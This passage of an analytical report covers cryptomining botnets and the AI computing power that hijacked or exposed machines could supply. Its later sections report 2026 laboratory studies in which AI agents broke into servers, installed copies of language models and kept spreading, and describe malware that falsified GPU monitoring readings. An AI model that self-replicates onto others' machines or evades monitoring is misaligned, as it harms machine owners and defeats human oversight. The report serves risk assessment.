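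The algorithm changes probably did not cause all of these endings. Some campaigns in the data began in 2014 and may have ended long before April 2018, and most lasted less than a year. The data also ended only a month after the third change, so some operators may have been slow to update. But the smallest campaigns were the least likely to survive the first change, which fits the explanation that many of their operators couldn't easily update their hosts. Some criminals had paid other botnet owners to install their miners and would have had to pay again.

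An algorithm change might make no difference to victims. An outdated miner kept the processor just as busy, although it no longer earned anything. Any backdoor also stayed open, and an operator with a working command channel could send a new miner later. Smominru was still earning Monero in late 2019, after all three changes.

Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil suggested changing the mining algorithm more often and designing the changes to hinder botnets as well as specialized mining chips. That would raise costs for criminals who rent access to other people's botnets, but Smominru's operators could update their hosts by replacing files on a few servers. The method also depends on the hosts doing work that an outside network has to accept, so it would have had no effect on a botnet that sent spam.

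### Retadup

In 2019, French police and Avast disabled the Retadup worm on victims' machines. Retadup mostly mined Monero and did not depend on EternalBlue. It copied itself to USB sticks and other connected drives, then added shortcuts that looked like the existing folders. Anyone who opened a shortcut ran the worm. Silicon UK's *French Cyber Police Takedown Paris-based Botnet* also mentions emails promising easy money or erotic pictures.

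Avast's *Putting an end to Retadup* describes how the company began to watch the worm closely in March 2019 and found a flaw in the way infected machines received commands. Whoever controlled the command server could use the flaw to disable the malware. Most of the victims were in Latin America, but most of the command infrastructure was in France, so at the end of March Avast proposed this to the cybercrime unit of the French Gendarmerie.

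The preparations took about three months. The police got a copy of the server's disk from the hosting company and presented the plan to a prosecutor, while Avast tested the method on its own machines. They had to work in secret because the operators could run any program on the infected computers. Avast feared that if the operators noticed, they would send out ransomware to make a last profit. According to Avast, mining had until then given the operators a very good passive income. One payment address had received 53.72 XMR, about $4,200, in nearly a month, and the group probably earned more through other mining pools.

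The prosecutor agreed in July, and the police replaced the command server with their own. In Futura's *FIC 2020 : la cybergendarmerie fait l'autopsie de l'anéantissement d'un réseau de botnets* (2020), the gendarme who led the team says that each infected computer contacted the server every 30 seconds. Several thousand did so in the first second. If "several thousand" means 3,000 to 5,000, and the contacts were spread evenly over the 30 seconds, between 90,000 and 150,000 computers were online then. This rough estimate suggests that only a minority of the infected machines were available at any one time.

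The FBI took down the American part of the infrastructure, and by 8 July the operators had lost control of the whole botnet. Mining stopped as well, because the hosts got their mining jobs from the command server.

Avast confirmed 850,000 neutralised infections when it announced the operation in August. Later French figures were higher, at 1,261,000 computers in InCyber's *A release of digital hostages* and more than 1.3 million in Futura. The count would have kept rising as people switched on machines that had been off since July. Each infected machine sent an identifier based on its disk's serial number, so these totals may be more reliable than a count of IP addresses.

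Avast says the malware destroyed itself, but the gendarme says his team did not disinfect anything. His team sent the malware an empty update file, which he says left it on each computer as an inert shell.

The two accounts may well describe the same thing. Retadup consisted of a malicious script and a legitimate program that ran it. An update that replaced the script with an empty file would have disabled the malware but could have left the legitimate program and the startup entries behind. Either way, nobody could control the computer through Retadup any longer.

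The difference mattered legally because, according to the gendarme, the prosecutor's office had warned that using a script to neutralise the botnet would be illegal. Avast says its method did not make the victims' computers run any extra code. Watin-Augouard, a retired general, writes in InCyber that the police never connected to the victims' computers, because the computers always contacted the server first.

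Even so, some lawyers asked whether French police could do this to machines in other countries. Watin-Augouard answers that France acted in good faith, did no damage and had no time to negotiate separately with every country involved. The police also decided not to warn each owner, because tracing them would have taken too long and criminals often imitate official warnings.

Owners of infected computers had been trying to remove Retadup themselves for years. The five most popular removal videos on YouTube had a combined total of more than 250,000 views. Such tutorials covered the variants whose filenames were easy to search for, but Avast found none for the variants that used random names.

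### Could the same method have worked on Smominru?

Smominru's hosts regularly downloaded and ran programs from the operators' servers, so anyone who controlled those servers could have sent out a removal program. This could probably have worked in part.

Getting control of Smominru's servers would have been difficult. Retadup's command server regularly moved between countries, and Futura calls it lucky that the server was in France at the time. The police replaced it before it moved again. Smominru had 20 or more servers, which were spread across the United States, Malaysia and Bulgaria and backed one another up. The authorities would have had to seize nearly all of them at once, because a single remaining server might have given hosts a new list of addresses. In January 2018, defenders interrupted only part of this system, and the operators recovered within days.

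An empty file would not have been enough to remove Smominru either, because its components could reinstall one another. A removal program would have had to delete all of them and then repair the disk's startup code, and a mistake in the repair could have left a computer unable to start. This would have meant running new code on victims' machines, which the French prosecutor's office had ruled out for Retadup. Unpatched machines could also have been reinfected.

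A simpler seizure could still have cut the operators off from most of their hosts, though it would have left the malware in place. Defenders still use that approach against much larger botnets. In June 2026 the Dutch police and National Cyber Security Centre took down a botnet that had infected at least 17 million devices. They acted against 200 servers in the Netherlands, according to NCSC (2026).

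Botnet developers also learn from such operations. In February 2026 Unit 42 found a new version of the Kimwolf botnet with a backup command channel through the anonymity network Tor. Its developers had added the channel in response to attempts to take down their servers in December 2025, so the change took them about two months at most.

### How long the botnets lasted

Sophos traced Smominru's earliest activity to 2016 and found it still active in December 2019. It was still active in October 2021. Avast's *The King is Dead, Long Live MyKings!* says that the company had protected more than 144,000 customers from the botnet's clipboard stealer since the start of 2020. Because Avast blocked the malware on these customers' machines, the figure doesn't measure the botnet's size, but it does show that the operators were still reaching many new machines.

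The latest public sightings seem to be from 2023, more than five years after the sinkhole and the address ban. Darktrace's *Royal Pains*, published that December, describes infections on several customers' networks between March and August, and Darktrace had seen others as early as August 2022. The victims included companies in entertainment, mining, health and transport.

There appear to be no public reports of Smominru from 2025 or 2026. It may have ended, or security companies may have stopped writing about it. The botnet was active during the more than two years between Avast's report and Darktrace's.

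Nobody seems to have recorded when Adylkuzz ended. Choopa and Cloudflare responded quickly in May 2017, which must have disrupted it, but Proofpoint had expected to find many more command servers. The botnet's original 2017 miner would have stopped earning on 6 April 2018 unless the operators updated it, though some hosts may have stayed infected for longer.

It is just as unclear when WannaMine ended. Panda Security reported it in October 2017, and the sample that Rodríguez Fernández analysed for Spain's cybersecurity institute dated from the end of 2019, so it was in use for at least two years.

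### How long the vulnerable machines lasted

The Indexsinas worm is the best evidence that EternalBlue still worked years later. It began attacking Guardicore's sensors at the start of 2019. Mordekoviz and Harpaz reported that its operators were still running and maintaining it in June 2021, more than four years after Microsoft released the patch. The attacks came from machines at hotels, universities, medical centres, government agencies and telecommunications companies, and most of these machines were probably victims themselves.

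Mordekoviz and Harpaz also cited the search engine Shodan, which counted more than 1.2 million SMB servers that anyone on the internet could reach. They thought many were still vulnerable but gave no number. TechCrunch's 2018 figure of 919,000 covered only servers that Shodan had listed as vulnerable to EternalBlue, so the higher total is not evidence that the problem had grown. There seems to be no newer public count of machines that are both exposed and unpatched.

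Many of these infections probably end when owners retire or upgrade their machines. Most of Smominru's victims in 2019 ran old versions of Windows, and each one retired or upgraded leaves the exploit one fewer target. But this can take many years, especially for a server that still works and that nobody wants to interrupt.

Weak passwords are harder to eliminate, because people keep creating new ones. Updating a server doesn't protect it from attackers who have its password on their list. AhnLab's *Statistics Report on Malware Targeting Windows Database Servers in Q4 2025* describes continuing attacks on Microsoft SQL Server, one of Smominru's main ways in. The number of attacks had been falling but rose suddenly in December 2025. Some attackers installed miners and others installed ransomware. One of the ransomware groups, Trigona, looks for exposed servers with simple passwords.

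## How much AI computing would the same machines provide?

If all 526,000 machines in Smominru's sinkhole count had run AI software at once, they could have done about as much arithmetic as 27 Nvidia H100s. AI companies install these chips in data centres by the tens of thousands. The machines could have read data from memory about as fast as 1,600 H100s, and memory speed matters more when a language model is generating text. But the mining income suggests that far fewer machines were available, which would reduce the two figures to about 2 and 110 H100s.

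### What the machines were

The best evidence on the hardware comes from the operators' records. Harpaz found that most of the infected machines had one to four processor cores, the units that run a program's instructions. More than 200 had over eight cores, and one had 32. She describes the infected machines as mainly small servers. Since 85 percent ran Windows 7 or Windows Server 2008, much of the hardware was probably five to ten years old by 2019.

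The larger machines add little to the total. Even if all 200 had 32 cores each, together they would have had 6,400 cores, compared with 180,000 for 90,000 machines with two cores each.

Harpaz doesn't report the machines' processor speed or memory size, so any conversion relies on guesses about an ordinary old machine. This one assumes that a typical host had two 3 GHz cores, each doing eight operations per cycle, for a total of about 50 billion operations a second. It also assumes that the host had 4 GB of memory, about half of it free, and could read 10 GB a second from memory, roughly what one memory module of that period could supply. A good four-core PC from 2012 could have done several times as much arithmetic. The conversion also assumes that the hosts of January 2018 resembled those of August 2019.

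### Two conversions

NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI. That figure assumes the chip skips some of the numbers in a model. Without skipping, the speed is half that, about 990 trillion. The chip has 80 GB of its own memory and can read 3.35 TB from it per second.

| | One old host | 526,000 old hosts | One H100 | H100s needed to match |
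|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 50 billion | 26,300 trillion | 990 trillion | 27 |
| Memory read per second | 10 GB | 5,260 TB | 3.35 TB | 1,570 |

Counts of the world's AI chips usually compare only arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* defines an H100-equivalent by 8-bit operations, and uses a chip's 16-bit speed if it can't do 8-bit work. An H100 is twice as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as at 16-bit, so this definition lowers the estimate for the botnet to about 13 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world total at more than 15 million, so half a million hijacked PCs would have added less than a millionth.

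The two conversions differ so much because the H100 can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, compared with only five for the old host.

### Writing text and reading it

A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. The processor has to read every weight the model uses to produce a token, then read them all again for the next one.

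Poperszky (2026), in *Pipeline-Native Transformers*, calculates that this takes only four operations per byte, because each weight in a common compressed format takes up half a byte and is used in two operations. An H100 writing a single text this way would leave almost all of its arithmetic capacity unused, while the old host's arithmetic capacity and memory bandwidth would be close to balanced. Expanding the compressed weights also takes some work, so the old host might well run out of arithmetic capacity first, in which case the figure of 1,600 H100s overstates the botnet's computing power.

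A small model with 3 billion weights fills 1.5 GB. An old host that reads 10 GB a second from memory could generate at most six or seven tokens a second, about as fast as a person reads. The H100's limit would be around 2,200 tokens a second.

In practice the H100 falls well short of that limit. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured four Nvidia chips running models of 7 to 8 billion weights and generating one text at a time. The L4, a small server chip rated at 300 GB a second, reached about 81 percent of its rated memory speed, while the H100 reached only 27 percent. If the old hosts reached 80 percent of their rated speed, all 526,000 would match roughly 4,700 H100s instead of 1,600. But someone who had paid for H100s would not keep running them one text at a time for long.

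The bandwidth figure applies only if the whole model fits in one host's memory. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 4 GB in the same compressed format, too much for a PC with 2 GB free. The PC would have to read the rest from its disk, and if an old hard disk delivers 0.1 GB a second, reading the other 2 GB would take 20 seconds per token. As *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the processor also keeps in memory intermediate results for everything the model has read and written so far. With long texts, these results can take up as much memory as the weights, and the processor has to read them again for every token. So the old hosts could realistically have run only models of about 3 billion weights, and only with fairly short texts.

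When a model reads a long text, by contrast, the processor can handle many tokens together, so it loads each weight once and uses it many times. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) notes that the speed of arithmetic often limits this stage. That matters for AI agents, programs in which a language model decides what to do next, because they may read long files and program output before writing a short reply.

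Suppose an agent with the 3-billion-weight model reads 10,000 new tokens and writes 500. An old host would take 20 minutes to do the reading and 75 seconds to do the writing. An H100 working at its theoretical speed would do both in under 0.3 seconds. For this task, the 526,000 hosts would match about 117 H100s, which is much closer to the figure based on arithmetic than to the one based on bandwidth.

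### Allowing for hosts that weren't available

All of this assumes 526,000 machines working around the clock, but Smominru earned only as much as 24,000 to 88,000 full-time PCs would have.

| | Hosts | H100s by arithmetic | H100s by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the sinkhole count | 526,000 | 27 | 1,570 |
| Full-time equivalent, high | 88,000 | 4.4 | 263 |
| Full-time equivalent, middle | 37,000 | 1.9 | 110 |
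| Full-time equivalent, low | 24,000 | 1.2 | 72 |

The discount carries over to AI if, as seems likely, most of the missing machines were switched off, cleaned or broken.

The discount is too small in one respect. The 3-billion-weight model needs 1.5 GB of memory, while a copy of the mining calculation needs about 2 MB, so some machines that mined well could not have run the model. On the others, it would have used most of the free memory, which might have alerted owners who never noticed a miner. Each new host would also have had to download the model, adding up to 4.5 to 7 TB a day at 3,000 to 4,700 daily infections, unless hosts on the same network passed it to each other.

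### Why the hosts couldn't easily run one large model together

With 2 GB free on each, 37,000 hosts have 74 TB of memory in total, enough for any model. Running a model across them would be difficult because they would have to work together on every token.

The usual way to split a model over slow connections is to give each host a consecutive part of it. The first host runs its part and sends the result to the next, and so on down the chain. The last host produces a token and sends it back to the first, which needs it to start on the next token.

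Suppose a 120 GB model is split across 30 hosts holding 4 GB each, which is more than a typical old host had to spare. If a message takes 50 milliseconds to travel between hosts, each token needs 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 seconds for the messages alone, and a 500-token reply would take 12.5 minutes. More bandwidth would hardly help, since each message is small and most of the 50 milliseconds is travel time. Ma and Patterson likewise argue that delay matters more than bandwidth for small, frequent messages in data centres. *LIMINAL* (2025) also treats the delay in coordinating chips as one of the basic limits on how fast a model can generate text.

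On the old hosts, reading the model's weights would take longer than sending messages between machines. Each host would need 0.4 seconds to read its 4 GB, which adds 12 seconds per token over the whole chain. Many large models now use only a fraction of their weights for any one token. If that fraction were a twentieth, reading would take 0.6 seconds per token, and the messages would again take longer.

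Splitting every layer of the model across all the hosts would let them read their shares of the weights at the same time, but they would have to exchange results, typically twice per layer. A model with 80 layers would need 160 exchanges per token, which would take 8 seconds at 50 milliseconds each. This method works well inside a data centre, because Nvidia's links between H100s carry 900 GB a second with very little delay.

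A chain also stops when any one of its hosts stops. If each host has a 95 percent chance of staying on for the next hour, a chain of 30 has a 21 percent chance of running through the hour. The operator could keep spare hosts for each part of the model, but that takes more machines.

### What batching recovers

Batching means working on many texts at once, so the first host in the chain can start on another text while the second handles the previous one. With about 34 texts in progress, all 30 hosts would be constantly busy, and the chain would finish a token every 0.4 seconds. Each text would still get only one token every 13.5 seconds. That might be fast enough for sending thousands of emails, but an agent that has to react to what it finds on a network would be extremely slow.

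The 37,000 full-time hosts could form about 1,200 such chains, which together would generate about 3,000 tokens a second. Two H100s can hold the same 120 GB model and, processing 60 texts at once, could in theory generate a total of about 3,300 tokens a second, ignoring the memory needed for the texts themselves.

H100s benefit so much from batching because they have spare arithmetic capacity. An H100 can use each weight it reads for about 70 texts before arithmetic becomes the limit, while an old host has almost no capacity left after one. So for anyone generating many texts, the botnet drops from the equivalent of 1,600 H100s to about 27. It probably wouldn't fall quite that far, because each text has its own store of intermediate results, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* points out that batching doesn't reduce the time spent reading those.

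Volunteers have run large models over the internet, but with better hardware. In 2022 the developers of Petals, a project that splits models across volunteers' GPUs (graphics processors, which run most AI models), reported about one token a second from a model with 176 billion weights. That is roughly the speed the delay in the example would allow if reading took almost no time. In 2025 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, partly on GPUs that contributors connected from around the world. Each contributor's machines ran the complete model, so they didn't have to exchange data for every token and the internet's delays mattered much less. An old PC with 2 GB free could not have taken part because it couldn't hold the complete model.

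### What a botnet of 2026 could hold

Ordinary computers have improved since Smominru. Poperszky puts a modern processor at about a trillion operations a second, 20 times the figure assumed for the old host, and its memory bandwidth at 50 GB a second, five times the old figure. Replacing Smominru's 37,000 full-time hosts with such machines would raise the botnet's capacity from the equivalent of 2 H100s to 37 when measured by arithmetic speed, and from 110 to about 550 when measured by memory bandwidth.

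The extra memory may matter more than the speed, because a PC with 16 GB can hold a much better model than one with 4 GB. On a rented server with 32 virtual cores and no GPU, Poperszky got 5.94 tokens a second from a 31-billion-weight model he had designed for such processors. A conventional model of similar size ran at 4.75 tokens a second with the widely used program llama.cpp. These speeds are slow but usable, and they don't require a chain of hosts.

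GPUs would change the total much more. A graphics card that reads 300 GB a second, like the L4, has as much memory bandwidth as 30 old hosts. If one in 30 of Smominru's 526,000 machines, or about 17,500, had had such a card, the botnet's memory bandwidth would have doubled. Many infected PCs would have one today if the malware spread among gamers, but very few would if it spread through old office PCs.

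Attackers can also look for machines that already run AI models. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, searched for computers running Ollama, a free program for running language models on your own hardware. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. Over 293 days, the researchers found 175,108 exposed hosts in 130 countries.

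As with Smominru's sinkhole, the total was counted over a long period, so it overstates how many machines anyone could use at once. The scans found 36 percent of the hosts only once. About 23,000 kept reappearing, and about 5,000 had capable models and an average uptime of 87 percent. Anyone who found one of these open hosts could send it requests without infecting it.

SentinelLABS doesn't give the hosts' hardware. Censys' *Ollama Drama* suggests using the size of the running model as an indirect clue, because a GPU needs at least that much memory to hold it. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion weights, or 4 to 7 GB when compressed, which fits on many gaming cards. If each of the 5,000 reliable hosts had a GPU like the L4, together they would match the bandwidth of about 390 H100s, more than three times the figure for Smominru's full-time hosts. If they all ran their models on CPUs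 instead, they would match about 65 H100s.

Criminals have already started to collect such machines. *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (Markovic, 2026) describes a botnet called PoeLLM that has been running since April 2026. Most of its victims seem to be servers with vulnerable versions of Ollama or LiteLLM. The malware mines cryptocurrency on them and uses them to look for new victims. But some of the 3,400 servers may have no GPU, because LiteLLM mainly passes requests on to models that run elsewhere, and hundreds of the victims ran a PDF converter or a tool for managing code.

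### ShadowRay 2.0

The clearest case of a mining botnet on AI hardware is a campaign that the security company Oligo discovered in November 2025. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes how attackers took over clusters, groups of machines that work together, through Ray, an open-source program that divides AI work among the machines. Ray accepts jobs over the network without a password. Its developers have never patched this because they say people should run Ray only inside a closely controlled network, so even a fully updated copy is open to attack if its owner puts it on the internet.

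The attackers sent a harmless test job to many addresses, then submitted a real job to the servers that contacted them in response. On a cluster, that job used Ray's scheduler to run the malware on every machine, so the attackers didn't need EternalBlue or stolen passwords to spread inside it. The malware listed the available processors and GPUs and claimed 60 percent of them, which left the owner enough to keep working. The code had the detailed comments typical of a language model's output, so Lumelsky and Elbaz concluded that the attackers had probably used one to write it.

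Infected clusters also tested other Ray servers around the world, and the attackers sent the full malware to those that proved vulnerable. Lumelsky and Elbaz call the campaign self-propagating, but the infected clusters seem only to have searched for targets, while the attackers handled the infection, which they may well have automated. After GitHub blocked the account from which victims downloaded the malware, the attackers were using a new one within two hours.

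The attackers particularly wanted clusters with A100s, the Nvidia chips that preceded the H100. On one machine, the hidden miner used 23.9 GB of GPU memory while Ray's dashboard showed the GPU as idle. Lumelsky and Elbaz give no total for the machines infected, but one cluster had more than a thousand. They estimate that renting that cluster would cost over $3 million a year, and that an A100 costs $3 to $4 an hour. At $3.50 an hour, $3 million would rent about 100 A100s for a year, so most of the machines in that cluster probably didn't have an A100.

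More than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet by late 2025, up from a few thousand when Oligo reported the first attacks in March 2024. Some are decoys that researchers run to attract attackers, and Oligo confirmed only a portion of the servers as vulnerable or already infected. Nobody has published how many have GPUs. Markovic's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) counts GPU servers specifically and reports hundreds exposed through a monitoring tool, although the flaw lets an attacker crash the tool but not take over the server.

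A small number of GPU servers would provide more AI computing than Smominru. According to the *H100 white paper*, an A100 with 80 GB of memory reads about 2 TB a second, the same as 200 old hosts combined. It also does about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the same as 6,200 old hosts combined.

| | Machines | H100s by arithmetic | H100s by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smominru, every counted host | 526,000 | 27 | 1,570 |
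| Smominru, full-time equivalent | 37,000 | 1.9 | 110 |
| The same number of modern PCs without GPUs | 37,000 | 37 | 550 |
| Servers with one A100 each | 3,000 | 950 | 1,790 |

Three thousand servers would be 1.3 percent of the exposed Ray servers. Matching the bandwidth of Smominru's full-time hosts alone would take 185 A100s, which fit in 24 eight-chip servers. Each server has 640 GB of GPU memory and fast links between its chips, so it can run the 120 GB model from the earlier example at full speed.

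Attackers may find it harder to hold on to the servers than to old PCs, because the servers' owners pay a lot for them and have more reason to check what they are doing. Attackers have responded by falsifying usage readings. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) describes an attack in late October 2026 that again began with an exposed Ray server. The attackers listed the server's GPUs and installed separate miners for the GPUs and the CPU. They also replaced part of Nvidia's monitoring software so that it reported 0 percent GPU use and a power draw of 100 to 200 watts. An H100 at full load can draw up to 700 watts, and a meter on the server's power supply would still show the difference.

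A botnet that runs AI could also use old and new machines differently. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm in a laboratory network that ran its language model only on hosts with a GPU. Copies on weaker machines sent their queries to those hosts. With that design, an old office PC doesn't need room for a model and is useful because of the other computers it can reach.

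## What can worms that carry a language model do so far?

In laboratory experiments in 2026, AI agents broke into computers, installed working copies of a language model on them and attacked new targets from there. The targets had flaws that were easy to exploit and no defences, and the researchers had told the agents to spread. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of such a worm outside a laboratory.

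### A week on a vulnerable network

Guan and colleagues tested their worm on a mock company network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, office workstations and small connected devices. The team planted at least one flaw in every machine, such as an unpatched program or a default password. The planted flaws included the one that EternalBlue exploits. In each of 15 runs, the researchers released one copy of the worm and left it alone for seven days.

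The worm used a freely available model from 2025, small enough to run on a single A100 GPU. On average, it correctly identified 31.3 flaws, gained administrator access to 23.1 hosts and copied itself to 20.4. The paper gives the exploited share of the network as 73.8 percent, but that figure is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 flaws identified. The worm gained administrator access to 70 percent of the network's 33 hosts and copied itself to 62 percent.

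The worm sometimes rewrote parts of its code, so the team also checked each host from outside. These counts therefore don't depend on the worm's own logs.

Individual attacks failed more often than they succeeded. The worm gained administrator access in 44 percent of its attempts, and once it had access, it copied itself 88 percent of the time. Multiplying the two gives a success rate of about 39 percent for a complete attack, close to the 37 percent estimated by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 467*. In two thirds of the failed break-ins, the model found the right flaw but wrote faulty code. Other copies then tried the same host again, often until one got in.

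Copying went well partly because the researchers gave the model ready-made tools for packaging and launching a copy. They did this because the model kept making mistakes when it installed software on unfamiliar systems. It had to solve the problem itself only when those tools failed.

In the main runs, a shared pool of GPUs answered every copy's queries, so those runs did not test whether the worm could run on stolen computing power. Five of the 33 machines represented hosts with a GPU, but the team had only 30 real GPUs for all its parallel networks. In a separate test with real GPUs, the worm installed its model and launched a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts. The worm therefore spread and hosted its own model, but in different experiments.

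The worm took about five days to reach half of the network because every target required hundreds of queries to the model, whereas WannaCry spread around the world within a day. The number of infected hosts grew at a fairly steady pace at first and then more slowly. A worm with plenty of targets would be expected to accelerate, but a network of 33 machines is probably too small to show this.

The team also set up three hosts with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model was trained. They gave the worm public documents about the flaws, which included attack instructions for two of them. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. This suggests that such a worm can use new flaws without retraining as long as it can read about them.

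### Copying a complete model to the next machine

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the full copying process on real GPUs at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities. They told an agent to break into a named server and set up a working model there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered queries.

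The open models, all from the Qwen family, copied their own weights. Claude and GPT run on their companies' computers and cannot access their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Gained full control of the target | Set up a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
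| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 of 37 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 35 of 36 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 30 of 47 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 25 of 31 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 of 48 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

Reports of the study have emphasised the jump from 6 to 81 percent within a year. The jump happened because the newer model was much better at moving about 119 GB of weights and getting them to run. Better hacking did not contribute, since Opus 4 had already taken over every target. Opus 4 transferred the complete weights in only eight runs, and in six of those the copy never responded.

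The hacking was easy by design. Each server had a single simple flaw and no defences, and the agent did not have to work out which server to attack. The flawed application also stored the login details the agent needed for the next step, which Air and colleagues acknowledge is rare in real applications. The targets had GPUs with 80 GB of memory. The success rates are therefore better evidence that an agent can install a model on a suitable host than that it can find one and break in.

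In one run, Qwen3.6-27B started on a rented machine in Canada and copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, using a different flaw each time. Nobody intervened after the first prompt. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total, or about 54 minutes each, and the researchers then stopped the run.

That was a single successful chain. In repeated tests with the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the success rate fell from 19 percent for the first copy to 9 percent for the second and 6 percent for the third. The later copies broke in more often than the original, so the decline came from failures during installation. In most of these runs, the researchers' software launched the next attack. When the agents had to launch it themselves, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 2 of 32 runs and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in 1 of 16.

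These rates are low, but a year earlier nobody had shown the whole process. *RepliBench* (Black et al., 2025) split self-replication into separate tasks and found that five leading models could do many of them, though none yet posed a credible threat.

### When would such a worm grow?

A worm's population grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one successor before someone removes it. The average is easy to write down:

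successors per copy = suitable hosts attacked before removal × success rate per attack

At a success rate of 6 percent, a copy has to attack about 17 suitable hosts to leave an average of 1.02 successors. At that rate, the population would need around 35 generations to double, and about a third of the copies would leave no successor.

The estimate of 17 attacks is uncertain. Two successes in 32 runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 2 to 20 percent, so the number of attacks needed could be anywhere from five to nearly 60. The third-generation copies also refused in 327 of 421 runs. With those refusals included, only 1.4 percent of runs succeeded, so a copy would need about 70 attempts. However, an attacker could avoid many of the refusals by rewording the prompt or retraining the model.

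Time would not be the main limit. Air and colleagues put each replication at 30 to 60 minutes, so 17 attempts would take 9 to 17 hours if failures take as long as successes. They also cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, which would leave time for hundreds of attempts.

Suitable hosts are much scarcer, because a host has to be reachable, have a flaw the model can exploit, and have a GPU large enough to run the model. If one host in 1,000 meets all three conditions, a copy has to examine about 17,000 hosts to make its 17 attempts. Air and colleagues also think finding such hosts is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test this.

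The mixed design that Guan's team used makes spreading easier because most hosts don't need a GPU, but the worm still has to replace the GPU hosts it loses. Break-ins succeeded 44 percent of the time and 22 of 32 installations worked, which gives each attempt on a GPU host about a 30 percent chance of success at both steps. Replacing one lost GPU host would therefore take more than three attempts on hosts with GPUs. If the worm can't tell from outside which hosts have GPUs, it would need about 22 attempts on the mock network, where one host in seven counted as a GPU host, and 1,650 in a company where only one in 500 does. I estimate that all the copies together made only about 50 attempts in a week.

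Palisade also built a public simulator of how fast copies could multiply. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that in the simulator's worst case, Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours. Sixteen rounds of 45 minutes give almost the same number if every copy attacks one new host per round and 81 percent of the attacks succeed. The next table repeats that calculation with the other success rates.

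| Success rate | Attacks needed for more than one successor | Copies after 16 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 81% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 2 | about 13,000 |
| 33% (Qwen3.6-27B) | 4 | about 100 |
| 19% (Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, first copy) | 6 | about 16 |
| 6% (agents that launched the next attack themselves) | 17 | 2 or 3 |

The result is very sensitive to the success rate. If the four runs in which Opus 4.6 refused are counted as failures, its rate falls to 72.5 percent and the total to about 6,100.

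Opus is also the wrong model for this calculation, because it was installing copies of Qwen, which would have attacked at something closer to Qwen's rate. Opus's rate would apply only if Opus itself carried out every later attack from Anthropic's computers, where the company could shut it off. Each copy of that Qwen model ran on two H100s, so 13,000 copies would occupy 26,000 H100s. The simulator avoids that problem by assuming an unlimited supply of targets. Palisade calls the scenario an upper limit, according to The Decoder, and a real outbreak would fall far short of it.

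### Small models on cheap devices

A worm that could run on ordinary devices would have far more targets. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic, write that small models may be months away from spreading across internet-connected ovens and TV boxes. One model with 9 billion weights got a language model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried.

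Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that their team also ran Google's Gemma 4, with 26 billion weights, across 15 Android TV boxes. The model worked but ran slowly on the boxes, which cost about $55 and had 4 GB of memory each, as much memory as an old PC in Smominru.

In another experiment, the team put a worm on one of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. With GLM-5.2, a larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the worm reached all eight computers in four of five trials. The smaller models could do many of the steps but couldn't combine them, so no model both spread by itself and ran on the cheap hardware. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

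The growth condition is stricter for a model that needs several devices. If one copy runs across 15 devices, that group has to capture more than 15 new devices before it fails, and losing a single device can make it fail. A smaller model would need fewer devices but would probably be worse at attacking.

One of the team's findings contrasts with the decline in Palisade's chain. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for their successors, the success rate for setting up a model rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. A worm might therefore get better at handling a common type of device as it spreads.

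The researchers still expect such a worm to spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days. At three days per doubling, the worm would take about 57 days to grow from one device to the 526,000 hosts in Smominru's sinkhole count.

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, rejected the whole conclusion. He pointed out that the researchers' software had launched the agents, that the prompts had told them to spread and that the target machines required no login. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote. The missing login is the most serious objection, because it means the eight-computer trial tested copying without a break-in. His point about the prompts matters less if the worry is a criminal, who would also tell the worm to spread.

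### What a patch can still do

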